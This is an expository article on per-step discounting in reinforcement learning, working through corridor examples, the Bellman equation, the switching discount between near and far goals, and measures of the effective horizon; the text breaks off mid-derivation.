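# Per-step discounting in reinforcement learning: the effective horizon and the choice between near and distant goals

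## Rewards, steps and the discount factor

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. At each time step, the agent acts and receives a number, the reward. Many actions lead to reward only much later. To compare rewards that arrive at different times, most methods multiply each reward by a fixed number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay. This number is the discount factor, usually written γ (gamma). With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives three steps from now counts as 10 × 0.9³ = 7.29.

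A discount factor γ below 1 favours rewards that come sooner. An agent may therefore take a small reward nearby instead of a larger one further away, depending on γ, the sizes of the rewards and how much longer the larger one takes to reach. Whether that choice is sensible depends on why the designer included γ.

### A corridor with a goal at one end

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the basic quantities with a corridor of five cells, with a goal at one end, a dead end at the other and three cells between them. The agent can move one cell towards the goal or one cell away from it. Entering the goal gives a reward of 1, and every other move gives 0. The run ends when the agent enters the goal or the dead end. We number the middle cells 1, 2 and 3, with cell 3 next to the goal.

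The agent's cell is its state, which means everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. An episode is one run from the start until the agent enters an end cell. Some tasks, such as keeping a chemical process at the right temperature, have no natural end and run continuously.

The return is the sum of the rewards from now on, each multiplied by its weight:

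G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the action the agent is about to take, and r_d is the reward at delay d, with weight γ^d. (Some textbooks start the count at one. That multiplies every return by the same constant and changes no comparison between them.) The weights fall slowly or very fast, depending on the second decimal of γ:

| Delay d | Weight at γ = 0.9 | Weight at γ = 0.99 |
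|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.000027 | 0.37 |

A reward delayed by 100 steps keeps more than a third of its undiscounted value when γ = 0.99, but only about one part in 38,000 when γ = 0.9. Over short delays the effect of discounting is mild. In Murphy's example with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, which is just enough to make the quicker route better.

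The designer chooses how long a step lasts, so γ means little without the step length. If an engineer halves the step length, every delay spans twice as many steps, and γ must be replaced by its square root (from 0.9 to about 0.95, for example) to keep each reward's weight the same for a given delay in clock time.

The value function gives, for each state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows a given policy. "Expected" means averaged over chance in both the environment and the policy. The action value, written Q, is the expected return when the agent first takes a given action and then follows the policy. An agent that knows the action values of the best possible policy needs no further planning, because it can pick the action with the highest value.

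The best policy in the corridor is obvious, so the numbers are easy to check. With γ = 0.9, moving towards the goal is worth 1 in cell 3, 0.9 in cell 2 and 0.81 in cell 1. Moving the wrong way from cell 2 is worth 0.729, since the agent can still turn round and reach the goal two steps late. With γ = 0, only the last step into the goal is worth anything, so an agent in cell 1 or 2 has no reason to prefer either direction.

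At the other extreme, γ = 1, both actions in cell 2 are worth exactly 1, because the agent can always reach the goal eventually and there is no penalty for taking longer. Murphy points out that such values give no short-term guidance. In this small task, a factor below 1 makes the agent take the shortest path.

### The Bellman equation

Take γ out of every term of the return after the first, and what remains in the brackets is simply the return from the next step. So a return is the reward now plus γ times the return from the next step on. The Bellman equation applies this to action values. The value of an action is the reward it brings at once, plus γ times the value of the best action in the state that follows, averaged over the states that might follow:

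Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · E[ max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

Here s is the state, a the action, R the expected immediate reward, s′ the next state and E the average. The equation makes the values computable by replacing an endless sum with a relation between neighbouring states. If the agent knows the transition probabilities and expected rewards, it can start with a guess of zero for every state and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. In the corridor, with γ = 0.9, the first sweep gives cell 3 its correct value of 1, the second gives cell 2 its value of 0.9, and the third gives cell 1 its value of 0.81. Each sweep extends the effect of the reward one cell further back, and the value is multiplied by γ with each cell.

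Usually the agent has no model of its environment and must learn from the moves it makes. It can use Monte Carlo estimation, which means waiting until the episode ends, adding up the discounted rewards it received, and moving its value estimate towards that total. This method needs complete episodes, and the totals vary a lot from one run to the next because each depends on chance at many steps.

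The alternative is bootstrapping, which trains a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate. Suppose the agent moves from cell 2 to cell 3, receives nothing, and currently estimates cell 3 at 0.5. The target for cell 2 is then 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the agent moves its estimate for cell 2 part of the way towards that target without waiting for the episode to end. The true value is 0.9, so the target will be wrong until the estimate for cell 3 improves. Bootstrapping is often far more efficient than Monte Carlo estimation, but it passes on errors as well as information. It still converges under suitable conditions when the values are stored separately in a table, but Murphy warns that it can diverge when a neural network replaces the table.

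### Why discount at all

The reason that textbooks tend to give first is arithmetical. An agent that receives a reward of 1 at every step for ever has an infinite undiscounted return, and so does one that receives 2, which leaves nothing to choose between them. With a factor below 1 the first return is 1/(1−γ), or 100 when γ = 0.99, and the second is twice that. The same holds for any rewards that stay within fixed bounds. (Maximising the average reward per step is another cure.)

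Discounting also makes the repeated updates converge. Dewanto and Gallagher (2021), in *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, describe the property responsible, called contraction. When the Bellman update is applied to any two sets of value estimates, the largest difference between them shrinks to at most γ times its former size. Repeating the update therefore brings every starting guess to the same values. In the corridor, the largest error goes from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81 and then to zero. Without discounting, the guarantee disappears, and the plain version of the procedure may never converge. Dewanto and Gallagher add that a lower discount factor reduces the random variation in some of the estimates from which agents learn, but introduces a systematic error.

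None of this makes γ a fact about the world, though economists treat it as one. In their models, the discount factor describes how willing a person is to trade consumption now for consumption later. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces the standard form to a derivation Koopmans published in 1960. He assumed impatience, meaning that people prefer the earlier of two otherwise equal rewards, and stationarity, meaning that their preferences depend on relative delays and not on calendar dates. Those axioms lead to a single constant factor between 0 and 1. Dewanto and Gallagher translate it into an interest rate of (1−γ)/γ per step, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 1% a step and γ = 0.9 to about 11%.

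The discount factor can also be read as a survival probability, without assuming that the agent prefers earlier rewards. If every reward counts in full whenever it comes, but the process stops permanently with probability 1−γ after each step, whatever the agent does, then a reward at delay d arrives only if the process survives d steps. This happens with probability γ^d, so the reward's expected contribution is γ^d times its size. The expected undiscounted sum of rewards therefore equals the discounted return. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the same idea using a random time T, with Pr(T = t) = (1−γ)γ^t. On this reading, γ = 0.99 means a 1% risk of stopping at every step, and a reward 100 steps away has a 37% chance of arriving.

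*Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) favours this account over the arithmetical one, which explains why a factor below 1 is convenient but not what the factor means. In its example, a process with a 70% chance of still running after 175,200 steps (the number of hours in twenty years) needs a γ of about 0.999998, much closer to 1 than the values common in practice. The expected number of steps before the process stops, counting the present one, is 1/(1−γ), so setting γ = 0.99 for hourly decisions implies a machine that lasts about four days on average.

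The reading is exact only if the risk is the same everywhere. A robot is more likely to break near a staircase than on a flat floor, and its own choices affect how often it goes near one. Dewanto and Gallagher note that a single constant γ may misdescribe the risk in such cases. Where the risk is constant, the discount describes the situation correctly and the agent should act on it. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) calls the chance of ending the hazard, and concludes that learning with a discount amounts to making the policy robust to the matching hazard.

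### When the discount belongs to the task, and when it does not

The dead end of the corridor now holds a second reward, worth 0.85. An agent in cell 1 can take it at once (the near goal, at delay 0) or walk to the original reward of 1 (the far goal, at delay 2). Either choice ends the episode. With γ = 0.9 the far goal is worth 0.81, so the agent takes the near one. With γ = 0.99 the far goal is worth 0.98, so the agent walks to it. The switching discount, the factor at which the two goals are worth the same, lies between 0.9 and 0.99.

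The agent with γ = 0.9 is right to choose the near goal if the run has a 10% chance of breaking off after every step. Agents that set out for the far goal would then collect 0.81 on average, while this one collects 0.85. But if the run never breaks off, and the designer chose 0.9 because it made training smoother but judges the agent by the size of the prize it collects, the agent scores 0.85 where it could have scored 1. It scores less even though it has maximised its objective perfectly, because that objective differs from the one the designer cared about.

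Dewanto and Gallagher call the second kind of discount artificial because it is part of the solution method, not the environment. In *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019) distinguish the learning metric, which the agent optimises, from the performance metric, by which people judge it. They call the resulting loss the metric gap, which is the difference in performance between the best policy for the performance metric and the best policy for the learning metric. In the corridor it is 0.15. Choosing the near goal can sensibly be called an error only when the discount is artificial. This is common because, as van Seijen and colleagues observe, the true objective is often a plain sum of rewards. Their example is the well-known 2015 work on Atari video games, which reported undiscounted game scores with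 a limit of five minutes per game.

Researchers train with a lower discount factor than the task specifies mostly because it works better. According to the thesis *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the factor should in principle come from the task, but with neural networks a factor below 1 generally gives much more stable results, even when the objective includes no discounting. In *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020) make part of this precise by showing that, for several bootstrapping methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a regularisation term to the training loss. This term is a penalty that discourages the model from fitting noise, and it can help when data are scarce.

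The harm from discounting is easiest to see when the agent decides when to stop. *Learning from Expert Factors* (2025) describes an agent that builds formulas to predict stock returns. The experiments used 300 large Chinese stocks and discount factors of 0.5, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 and 1, and both learning methods compared did best at 1. Any lower γ biases the objective towards short formulas, which the task itself gives no reason to prefer, so the agent stops before it reaches more complex and possibly better ones.

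*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports more mixed results. The agent adjusts a setting of a search algorithm while the algorithm runs, and the researchers judge the agent by the expected running time. Higher discount factors improved the final policies under two of the reward functions, especially on larger problems, but also made learning less stable.

A lower factor does not always widen the gap, either. Van Seijen and colleagues built small grid tasks in which the score is the plain sum of rewards over 12 steps. In one, the agent must accept a small penalty to reach a large reward later, and high factors do better. In another, an agent with a high factor takes a long route to the large object first and runs out of steps before it can collect the rest. With a low factor, it picks up the small object on the way and collects everything in time. They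 conclude that the best factor depends on the task and can lie anywhere between 0 and 1.

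## When a nearer, smaller reward beats a farther, larger one

In the short corridor with a reward at each end, the switching discount lies between 0.9 and 0.99. A few lines of algebra give the exact value for any two rewards at any two delays, as long as the agent can collect only one of them.

### The switching discount

Let the near goal be a reward r at delay a, and the far goal a larger reward R at a longer delay b. Their discounted values are γ^a · r and γ^b · R, so the agent prefers the far goal when

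γ^b · R > γ^a · r

Divide both sides by γ^a. Only the delay difference D = b − a is left in the exponent:

γ^D · R > r

Then divide by R:

γ^D > r/R

The far goal wins exactly when the weight of the extra delay is larger than the ratio of the small reward to the large one. Taking the D-th root gives the switching discount:

γ* = (r/R)^(1/D)

The agent goes to the far goal when γ is above γ* and to the near goal when γ is below it. At γ* it has no preference. Only one such factor exists because γ^D always increases with γ, but if a branch carries several rewards, the choice can switch more than once. In the short corridor, the near reward was 0.85, the far reward was 1, and the far goal was two steps farther away, so γ* = √0.85 ≈ 0.922.

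A longer corridor shows the effect better. The agent starts five steps from a reward of 1 to the left and fifty steps from a reward of 10 to the right. It receives the reward on its first action after reaching either end, so the delays are 5 and 50, and that action ends the episode. The far goal takes 45 more steps to reach, so the two goals have equal discounted value at γ* = (1/10)^(1/45) ≈ 0.9501.

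| γ | Value of near goal | Value of far goal | Agent goes | Break-even far reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.590 | 0.052 | left | 114.6 |
| 0.95 | 0.774 | 0.769 | left | 10.06 |
| 0.96 | 0.815 | 1.299 | right | 6.28 |
| 0.99 | 0.951 | 6.050 | right | 1.57 |

The last column shows how large the far reward would have to be to match the near one, which is about 115 at γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.95 the actual reward of 10 is slightly too small, and at γ = 0.96 the far goal is worth 59% more than the near one. The change is this abrupt because the ratio of the far value to the near value equals (γ/γ*)^D, and an exponent of 45 magnifies small differences in γ. If the far goal were only two steps farther away than the near one, instead of 45, moving from 0.95 to 0.96 would change the ratio by only 2%.

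Only the ratio r/R enters the formula, so doubling both rewards leaves γ* unchanged, but adding the same positive amount to both raises it. For example, a bonus of 100 for finishing at either end turns the rewards into 101 and 110, and γ* rises from 0.950 to 0.998. The far reward is still larger by 9, but that is now a small fraction of either reward, so it outweighs 45 steps of discounting only when γ is very close to 1.

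### Checking the formula on published examples

A solved exam problem from UT Austin has the same layout on a smaller scale, with exits worth 1 and 10 at delays 1 and 3. In the solution, comparing 10γ³ with γ shows that going right, toward the exit worth 10, is optimal when γ is at least 1/√10, or about 0.316. The formula gives the same threshold, (1/10)^(1/2).

*Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (Samiei, Precup and Masset, 2026) describes a "trap-jackpot fork" in which the left branch gives a reward of 10 immediately and the right branch gives 200 at delay 4. The paper reports that the agent prefers the left branch for γ below 0.5 and the right branch above it. The exact switch is slightly lower, at (10/200)^(1/4), or about 0.473. The paper's table lists values in steps of 0.1, with the right branch worth 5.12 at γ = 0.4 and 12.50 at γ = 0.5, so it only shows that the switch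 lies between those two. At γ = 0.48, the right branch is worth 10.6, so the agent already prefers it. This correction doesn't affect the paper's point that the discount factor determines which branch the agent takes.

An agent that estimates values imperfectly may choose inconsistently near the discount factor where its preference switches. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) tested a planning agent that could take a reward of 4 on every step or wait for a larger, later one. With γ up to 0.4, the agent always took the instant reward and collected 792 in total, while with γ of 0.6 or more it collected 33,000. At γ = 0.5 it behaved erratically, sometimes changing from one plan to the other. The paper attributes this to the small difference between the two discounted values at that γ, which allows a slight estimation error to change the choice.

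### Waiting does not reverse the choice

Suppose the agent in the long corridor must stand still for 100 steps before it can move. Both delays grow by 100 steps, so both values shrink by the same factor, γ^100. At γ = 0.96, each goal is worth about a sixtieth of its earlier value, and the far goal is still worth 59% more than the near one. *Decoupling Time and Risk* (2026) states more generally that under a constant discount factor, the relative weight of two dates k steps apart is γ^k, no matter when the first one falls.

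*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (2023) gives an example with a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. With γ = 0.75, these rewards are worth 42.2 and 34.8 at the start, and 56.3 and 46.4 one step later. The agent prefers the 100 both times, as it would with any discount factor below 100/110, or about 0.909.

People often don't discount by a constant factor. According to *Time Consistent Discounting* (2011), many prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but 30 days later would rather take $100 immediately than wait a day for $110. No constant daily factor can produce both choices, because the first requires a factor above 0.909 and the second requires one below it.

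*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) calls a way of discounting temporally consistent if an agent that prefers one sequence of rewards to another still prefers it when both start n steps later, for every n. The paper cites a proof, dating back to the economist Robert Strotz in 1955, that only weights proportional to γ^t have this property. Any other scheme, such as the hyperbolic discounting that psychologists use to describe people, can lead to preference reversals.

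Walking, unlike waiting, changes the comparison. Each step to the left brings the near goal one step closer and takes the far goal one step further away, so the difference between their delays grows by two. Each step to the right reduces it by two. Each step toward the goal the agent has chosen therefore slightly strengthens its preference for that goal, so it has no reason to turn round.

An accidental step can still change which goal the agent pursues. At γ = 0.95, the near goal's discounted value at the starting cell is less than 1% higher than the far goal's. If the agent slips one step to the right, the delay difference drops to 43 and the switching discount drops to 0.948, which is below γ, so the agent heads for the far goal.

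### What distance costs and what a larger reward buys

The same condition can be solved for the distance. Take logarithms of both sides of γ^D > r/R, and divide by ln γ, which is negative and so reverses the inequality:

D < ln(R/r) / ln(1/γ)

The right-hand side is the largest number of extra steps that the agent will accept for the larger reward.

| γ | Far reward 2 times as large | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |
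|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6.6 steps | 21.9 | 43.7 | 65.6 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 229 | 458 | 687 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 2,301 | 4,603 | 6,904 |

At γ = 0.99, an agent will travel up to about 229 extra steps for a reward ten times as large as the nearer one. A reward a hundred times as large extends this to only about 458 steps, because the required reward grows exponentially with the extra distance, increasing tenfold every 229 steps. For the agent to choose a goal 1,000 steps farther away, that goal's reward would have to be about 23,000 times as large.

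A designer who wants the agent to go further therefore gains little by making the far reward bigger. In the long corridor at γ = 0.9, a far reward of about 115 is enough to get the agent to take the 45 extra steps, but 90 extra steps would require about 13,000. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 has a much larger effect, multiplying every entry in the table by about ten. For γ close to 1, ln(1/γ) is approximately 1−γ, so the limit on D is roughly ln(R/r) times the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ).

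### Which starting cells lead to which goal

So far the agent has started five steps from the near goal. The two ends are 55 steps apart, so an agent that starts s steps from the near goal is 55 − s steps from the far one, and the delay difference is 55 − 2s. The far goal wins when

55 − 2s < ln(10) / ln(1/γ)

At γ = 0.9 the right-hand side is 21.9, so s must be at least 17 for the far goal to be worth more. At 16 steps from the near goal, the near goal is worth 0.185 and the far one 0.164. At 17 steps, the values are 0.167 and 0.182.

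| γ | Far goal wins from this many steps off the near goal |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 26 or more |
| 0.8 | 23 or more |
| 0.9 | 17 or more |
| 0.95 | 6 or more |
| 0.955 | 3 or more |
| 0.96 | every cell between the goals |

As γ rises, the last cell where the agent switches to the far goal is the one right next to the near goal, where the far goal is 53 steps farther away. The switch there happens at a γ of about 0.957, and above that value the agent walks to the far goal from anywhere between the two. As γ falls towards 0, the boundary between the two choices moves to the middle of the corridor and stops there, so the agent never crosses the middle to reach the smaller reward at any discount factor. With a very low γ, the agent goes to whichever goal is closer, which is the larger one when the agent is 28 or more steps from the near goal.

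Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, use almost the same map to study how animals search for food. Their forager moves along a line of sites, with a reward of 1 at site 0 and a reward of R at site d. From site s, it goes towards site 0 when γ^s > γ^(d−s) · R and towards site d when the inequality is reversed. Neither reward runs out, so a forager that stays at a site collects its reward on every step. This multiplies the value of both sites by 1/(1−γ), which cancels, so the condition is the same as for rewards that end the episode.

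The cancellation occurs only if both goals keep giving rewards. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi) compares a single reward of 1 now with a stream of rewards of 1 on every step from the next one on. The single reward is worth 1 and the stream is worth γ/(1−γ), so the agent switches to the stream at γ = 1/2, even though no reward in the stream is larger than the immediate one. If the right-hand end of the long corridor gave 10 on every step forever and the left-hand end still gave 1 once, the switching discount for the original starting cell would fall from 0.950 to about 0.902.

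Wolfe and Plotkin mostly assume that γ^d · R > 1, which makes the far site preferable even for a forager already at the near one. With R = 5 and d = 8, this requires γ above 0.818. When two foragers occupy the same site, they split its reward, so the condition becomes γ^d · R/2 > 1 and γ must be above 0.892.

The condition and the map apply only to an agent that knows both rewards. In their model, a forager that has never visited the far site values it at zero and keeps returning to site 0, whatever its discount factor, until random exploration takes it all the way to the other end.

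### When the first goal does not end the episode

The derivation assumed that the agent gets one reward or the other. If it can collect both, it has to choose an order. In the long corridor, an agent that goes left first collects 1 at delay 5, walks back and collects 10 at delay 60. An agent that goes right first collects 10 at delay 50 and 1 at delay 105. The comparison is now between

γ^5 + 10γ^60 and 10γ^50 + γ^105

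Going left first is better for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, for example, the discounted total is 6.42 going left first and 6.40 going right first. If the agent could have only one reward, it would choose the far one, which is worth 6.05 against 0.95 for the near one. But here it can collect both, and going left first only delays the large reward by ten steps.

The result depends on the rewards and distances. As γ approaches 1, it is better to visit first the goal with the higher reward per step of initial distance, and in this corridor the two goals are tied at 0.2 (1/5 and 10/50). If the far reward were 20, the agent would go right first for γ above about 0.957. If the episode also ended at the first goal, the agent would go right for γ above 0.936.

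With more than two rewards, the agent faces a version of the travelling salesman problem called the Discounted-Reward-TSP, which *Path Planning for Minimizing the Expected Cost until Success* (2018) describes. Each place holds a prize, and the best path maximises the sum of the prizes, each multiplied by γ to the power of the distance travelled before reaching it.

*Planning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) analyzes the two extremes of the discount factor γ when all rewards are equal. As γ approaches 0, only the time to the first reward matters, and always going to the nearest reward is close to optimal. As γ approaches 1, the best route minimizes the sum of the arrival times at the rewards. This route can differ from the shortest one, because a long early leg delays every later reward.

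Samiei and colleagues consider a variant of their fork in which the episode continues until the agent has collected everything. Collecting the nearby reward first then saves walking. If the jackpot disappears after a time limit, however, the agent must go there first to get it. The same is true in the long corridor if the far reward vanishes after 55 steps, because an agent that goes left first doesn't arrive until step 60. The agent must again choose between the small prize and the large one, and the discount factor at which its preference switches returns to almost exactly 0.95.

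### A cost for every step

Designers often charge the agent a small cost c for each step, to discourage dawdling. Over a delay of a steps, the discounted costs add up to c(1−γ^a)/(1−γ). If C stands for c/(1−γ), the value of the near goal becomes

γ^a · r − C(1−γ^a) = γ^a · (r + C) − C

The far goal has the same form, and the final −C is common to both. So a cost per step has the same effect on the choice as adding C to both rewards, and the far goal wins when

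γ^D > (r + C) / (R + C)

Adding the same amount to both rewards, as with the bonus of 100, brings their ratio closer to 1, so the agent needs a higher discount factor to prefer the far goal. A penalty of 0.1 per step also raises the discount factor at which the agent switches goals in the long corridor, from 0.950 to about 0.980. If the penalty is above 0.2, the 45 extra steps lose more than the extra 9 in reward, so the agent goes left at every discount factor, which is also the better choice without discounting.

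A positive reward per step can keep the agent away from both goals. In Swarthmore College's *Lab 5*, students work with a grid that has a close exit worth 1, a distant exit worth 10 and a cliff, which is a row of cells with a reward of −10. By default, each move goes in the intended direction only 80% of the time. The students look for values of the discount factor, the noise and the reward per step that make the agent take the short path along the cliff or the longer, safe path to each exit, and for values that make it avoid both exits. At γ = 0.9, a reward per step slightly above 1 would make the agent avoid both if it could stay clear of the cliff, because receiving 1 on every step forever is worth 1/(1−0.9) = 10, the same as the distant exit.

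Unequal step costs can also stop an agent from ever setting out for its goal. Suppose that standing still costs 1 per step, while the only way to the goal takes five steps that cost 3 each, after which the costs stop. Without discounting, the journey costs 15, while the cost of standing still grows without limit. At γ = 0.9, the journey costs 12.3 but standing still for ever costs only 10, so the agent never leaves. It sets out only if γ is above about 0.922. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues, 2026) derives conditions under which discounting makes an agent fail to reach its goal in this way. It recommends that designers minimise the true cost, such as time or energy, and let the task end at the goal, so that the total stays finite without a discount factor.

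### One goal and several routes

Discounting causes much less trouble when there is only one reward to reach. Two routes to the same goal have r = R, so the ratio r/R is 1, which is greater than γ^D for any positive D and any γ strictly between 0 and 1. The shorter route therefore always has the higher value. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this for tasks in which the agent must reach a target without first entering a failure state. If moves are deterministic, a successful path of N steps has a value of γ^N and an unsuccessful one has a value of zero, so the highest-value policy arrives safely in the fewest steps. A very low γ makes the value of a distant goal tiny but does not change the order of the routes.

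*Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* (2022) distinguishes two common ways to set up a goal-reaching task. The agent either receives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing on the way, or pays a penalty on every step until it arrives. Both favour the shortest path for any γ strictly between 0 and 1, but at γ = 1 only the per-step penalty does.

This works only if the outcome of each move is certain. Suppose that a short route reaches the goal in 5 steps with a probability of 0.8, while a long route always reaches it in 50. Their values are 0.8γ^5 and γ^50, the same as for a certain reward of 0.8 after 5 steps and a certain reward of 1 after 50. The agent takes the long route only if γ is above 0.8^(1/45), or about 0.995. At γ = 0.99, it accepts a one-in-five chance of failure to save 45 steps.

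*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines this trade-off in tasks where an automatic checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and longer responses delay the reward. It shows that for γ close enough to 1, the best policy first maximises the probability of success, then keeps successful responses as short as possible without lowering that probability. With a lower γ, the agent is not guaranteed to put accuracy first.

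### Random delays

If the arrival time τ is uncertain, a goal's weight is the average of γ^τ over the possible arrival times, with a weight of zero if the agent never arrives. *SUN* (2026) uses this form for a goal that ends the episode, and it holds whether individual moves are certain or random. Putting the average delay into the formula for γ* instead gives the wrong answer.

Suppose that the far goal in the long corridor takes either 10 or 90 steps to reach, with equal probability, instead of always 50. The average delay is still 50 steps, but at γ = 0.95 the average weight rises from 0.077 to (0.599 + 0.010)/2 = 0.304. The far goal is now worth almost four times as much, the same as if it were always about 23 steps away. The agent goes from narrowly preferring the near goal to strongly preferring the far one. If it must commit to a goal before it learns how long the journey will be,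 the switching discount drops from 0.950 to 0.725.

This follows from Jensen's inequality, a result about averages of curved functions. As t grows, γ^t falls steeply at first and then flattens. Arriving 40 steps early therefore adds more value than arriving 40 steps late removes, and the average of γ^τ is always at least as large as γ raised to the average delay. The gap depends on γ and the spread of the delays. At γ = 0.99, the uncertain goal is worth only 8% more than the sure one.

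When a random delay is the sum of many small, independent delays, it has almost the same effect as a fixed delay of the same average length. Suppose each attempted step in the corridor fails half the time and leaves the agent where it was. The average delays double to 10 and 100 steps. Delays fixed at those values would give a switching discount of 0.9747, while the exact calculation with random slips gives 0.9744.

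Economists have studied the same effect using time lotteries, in which the prize is fixed and the payment date is random. In *Time Lotteries and Stochastic Impatience*, DeJarnette, Dillenberger and colleagues (2020) point out that anyone who maximises expected discounted utility must prefer the random date to a sure one with the same average. In their experiment, which used real payments, almost all subjects violated this rule at least some of the time. According to *Monotone additive statistics* (2021), 2.9% of these subjects always took the random date over five such choices, 12.4% always took the sure one, and the rest chose each at least once.

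Whether this preference for uncertain delays is a fault depends again on where the discount comes from. If the process has a 5% chance of stopping after every step, the agent is right to prefer an even chance of arriving after 10 steps to a journey that always takes 50, because it is much more likely to collect the reward. If the designer added the discount only to make training easier and cares about the average time of arrival, the two journeys are equally good, since both average 50 steps, and the agent's strong preference between them comes entirely from γ.

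## Effective horizon: what a fixed discount factor caps

The effective horizon summarizes how far ahead rewards still count, and is usually defined as 1/(1−γ). This number appeared earlier as the expected life of a process that stops with probability 1−γ after each step, and as the factor that sets how many extra steps an agent accepts for a larger reward. The weight γ^d falls smoothly and never reaches zero, so there is no natural cutoff, and researchers choose different ones.

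### Measuring the horizon

A reward of 1 on every step forever has a discounted return of 1/(1−γ), the same as 1/(1−γ) steps of that reward without discounting. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) uses 1/(1−γ) in this way for regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one. If the expected regret is the same in every period, the discounted total equals 1/(1−γ) periods of undiscounted regret.

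Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, give 1/(1−γ) as a rule of thumb for how far ahead an agent optimises, and say that rewards beyond it have little influence. "Little" is loose here, because at γ = 0.99, where 1/(1−γ) is 100 steps, the rewards from delay 100 onwards still hold 37% of the total weight.

A stricter reader may prefer the half-life, ln 2 / ln(1/γ), which is the number of steps it takes for the weight to halve. Hutter (2006), in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, defines the effective horizon as the point beyond which about half of the total weight remains. For a constant γ this is the half-life again, and he calls 1/(1−γ) the quasi-horizon. (His introduction prints the horizon as roughly ln(1/γ), which would be 0.05 steps at γ = 0.95. His table of discounts has the correct formula.)

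The third measure leaves the cut-off open. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, defines the ε-effective horizon as the smallest number of steps H beyond which no more than a share ε of the total weight remains. The weights from delay H onwards add up to γ^H/(1−γ), and all the weights together to 1/(1−γ), so the remaining share is γ^H. Setting this equal to ε gives

H = log ε / log γ

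rounded up to a whole step. Aslanides (2016), in *AIXIJS*, describes it as the distance an agent can plan ahead while taking into account a share 1−ε of the available return.

| γ | 1/(1−γ) | Half-life | ε-horizon, ε = 10% | ε-horizon, ε = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 230 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,302 | 4,603 |

For γ close to 1, the three measures stay in nearly fixed proportions: the half-life is about 0.69 times 1/(1−γ), and the 1% horizon is about 4.6 times 1/(1−γ). The choice of measure therefore makes no difference when comparing two discount factors, but it makes a large difference to any claim about how far ahead one agent plans. At γ = 0.99, the half-life is 69 steps, 1/(1−γ) is 100 steps, and the 1% horizon is 459 steps.

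### Steps and seconds

All of these horizons are measured in steps, not seconds. Tallec and colleagues therefore separate algorithmic time, the number of actions the agent has taken, from physical time. A robot that acts 10 times a second with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, or 10 seconds. If an engineer raises the rate to 50 actions a second without changing γ, the horizon is still 100 steps but lasts only 2 seconds. As Tallec and colleagues point out, such an agent becomes more short-sighted as its steps get shorter.

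The general rule is to raise γ to the power of the new step length divided by the old, which gives the square root when the step is halved. *Time Discretization-Invariant Safe Action Repetition for Policy Gradient Methods* (2021) uses the same conversion. The fast robot's steps are a fifth as long, so it needs 0.99^(1/5), or about 0.998. This keeps the half-life in seconds exactly the same. The other common measure, 1/(1−γ), shifts slightly when converted to seconds, from 10 to 9.96, because it is only approximately proportional to the half-life.

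The same conversion applies when decision steps get longer. Designers often lengthen them by having the agent repeat each chosen action for several steps. If steps become four times as long, replacing γ with γ^4 keeps the horizon the same in physical time, so 0.99 becomes about 0.961. Actions of varying length, called options, need a separate power of γ for each length.

An engineer who forgets the conversion can change which goal the agent pursues. In the long corridor, with a reward of 1 five steps to the left and a reward of 10 fifty steps to the right, an agent with γ = 0.9 goes left. If each action instead moves the agent four cells, the extra 45 cells to the larger reward take only about 11 actions, and the discount per cell becomes 0.9^(1/4), or about 0.974. This is above the switching discount of 0.950, so the agent goes right, even though γ and the rewards are unchanged.

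Tallec and colleagues also rescale the rewards. If the agent earns reward at a given rate per second, a step one-fifth as long should yield one-fifth as much reward. A one-time reward for reaching a goal doesn't need rescaling, because the agent receives it only once, however short the steps are.

### How much the distant future can add

The sense in which a fixed γ caps foresight follows from a short calculation. Suppose that no reward is larger in size than R_max. Split the return at step H:

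G = (r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1)) + (γ^H·r_H + γ^(H+1)·r_(H+1) + …)

Each reward in the second bracket is at most R_max, so the bracket is at most

γ^H · R_max · (1 + γ + γ² + …) = γ^H · R_max / (1−γ)

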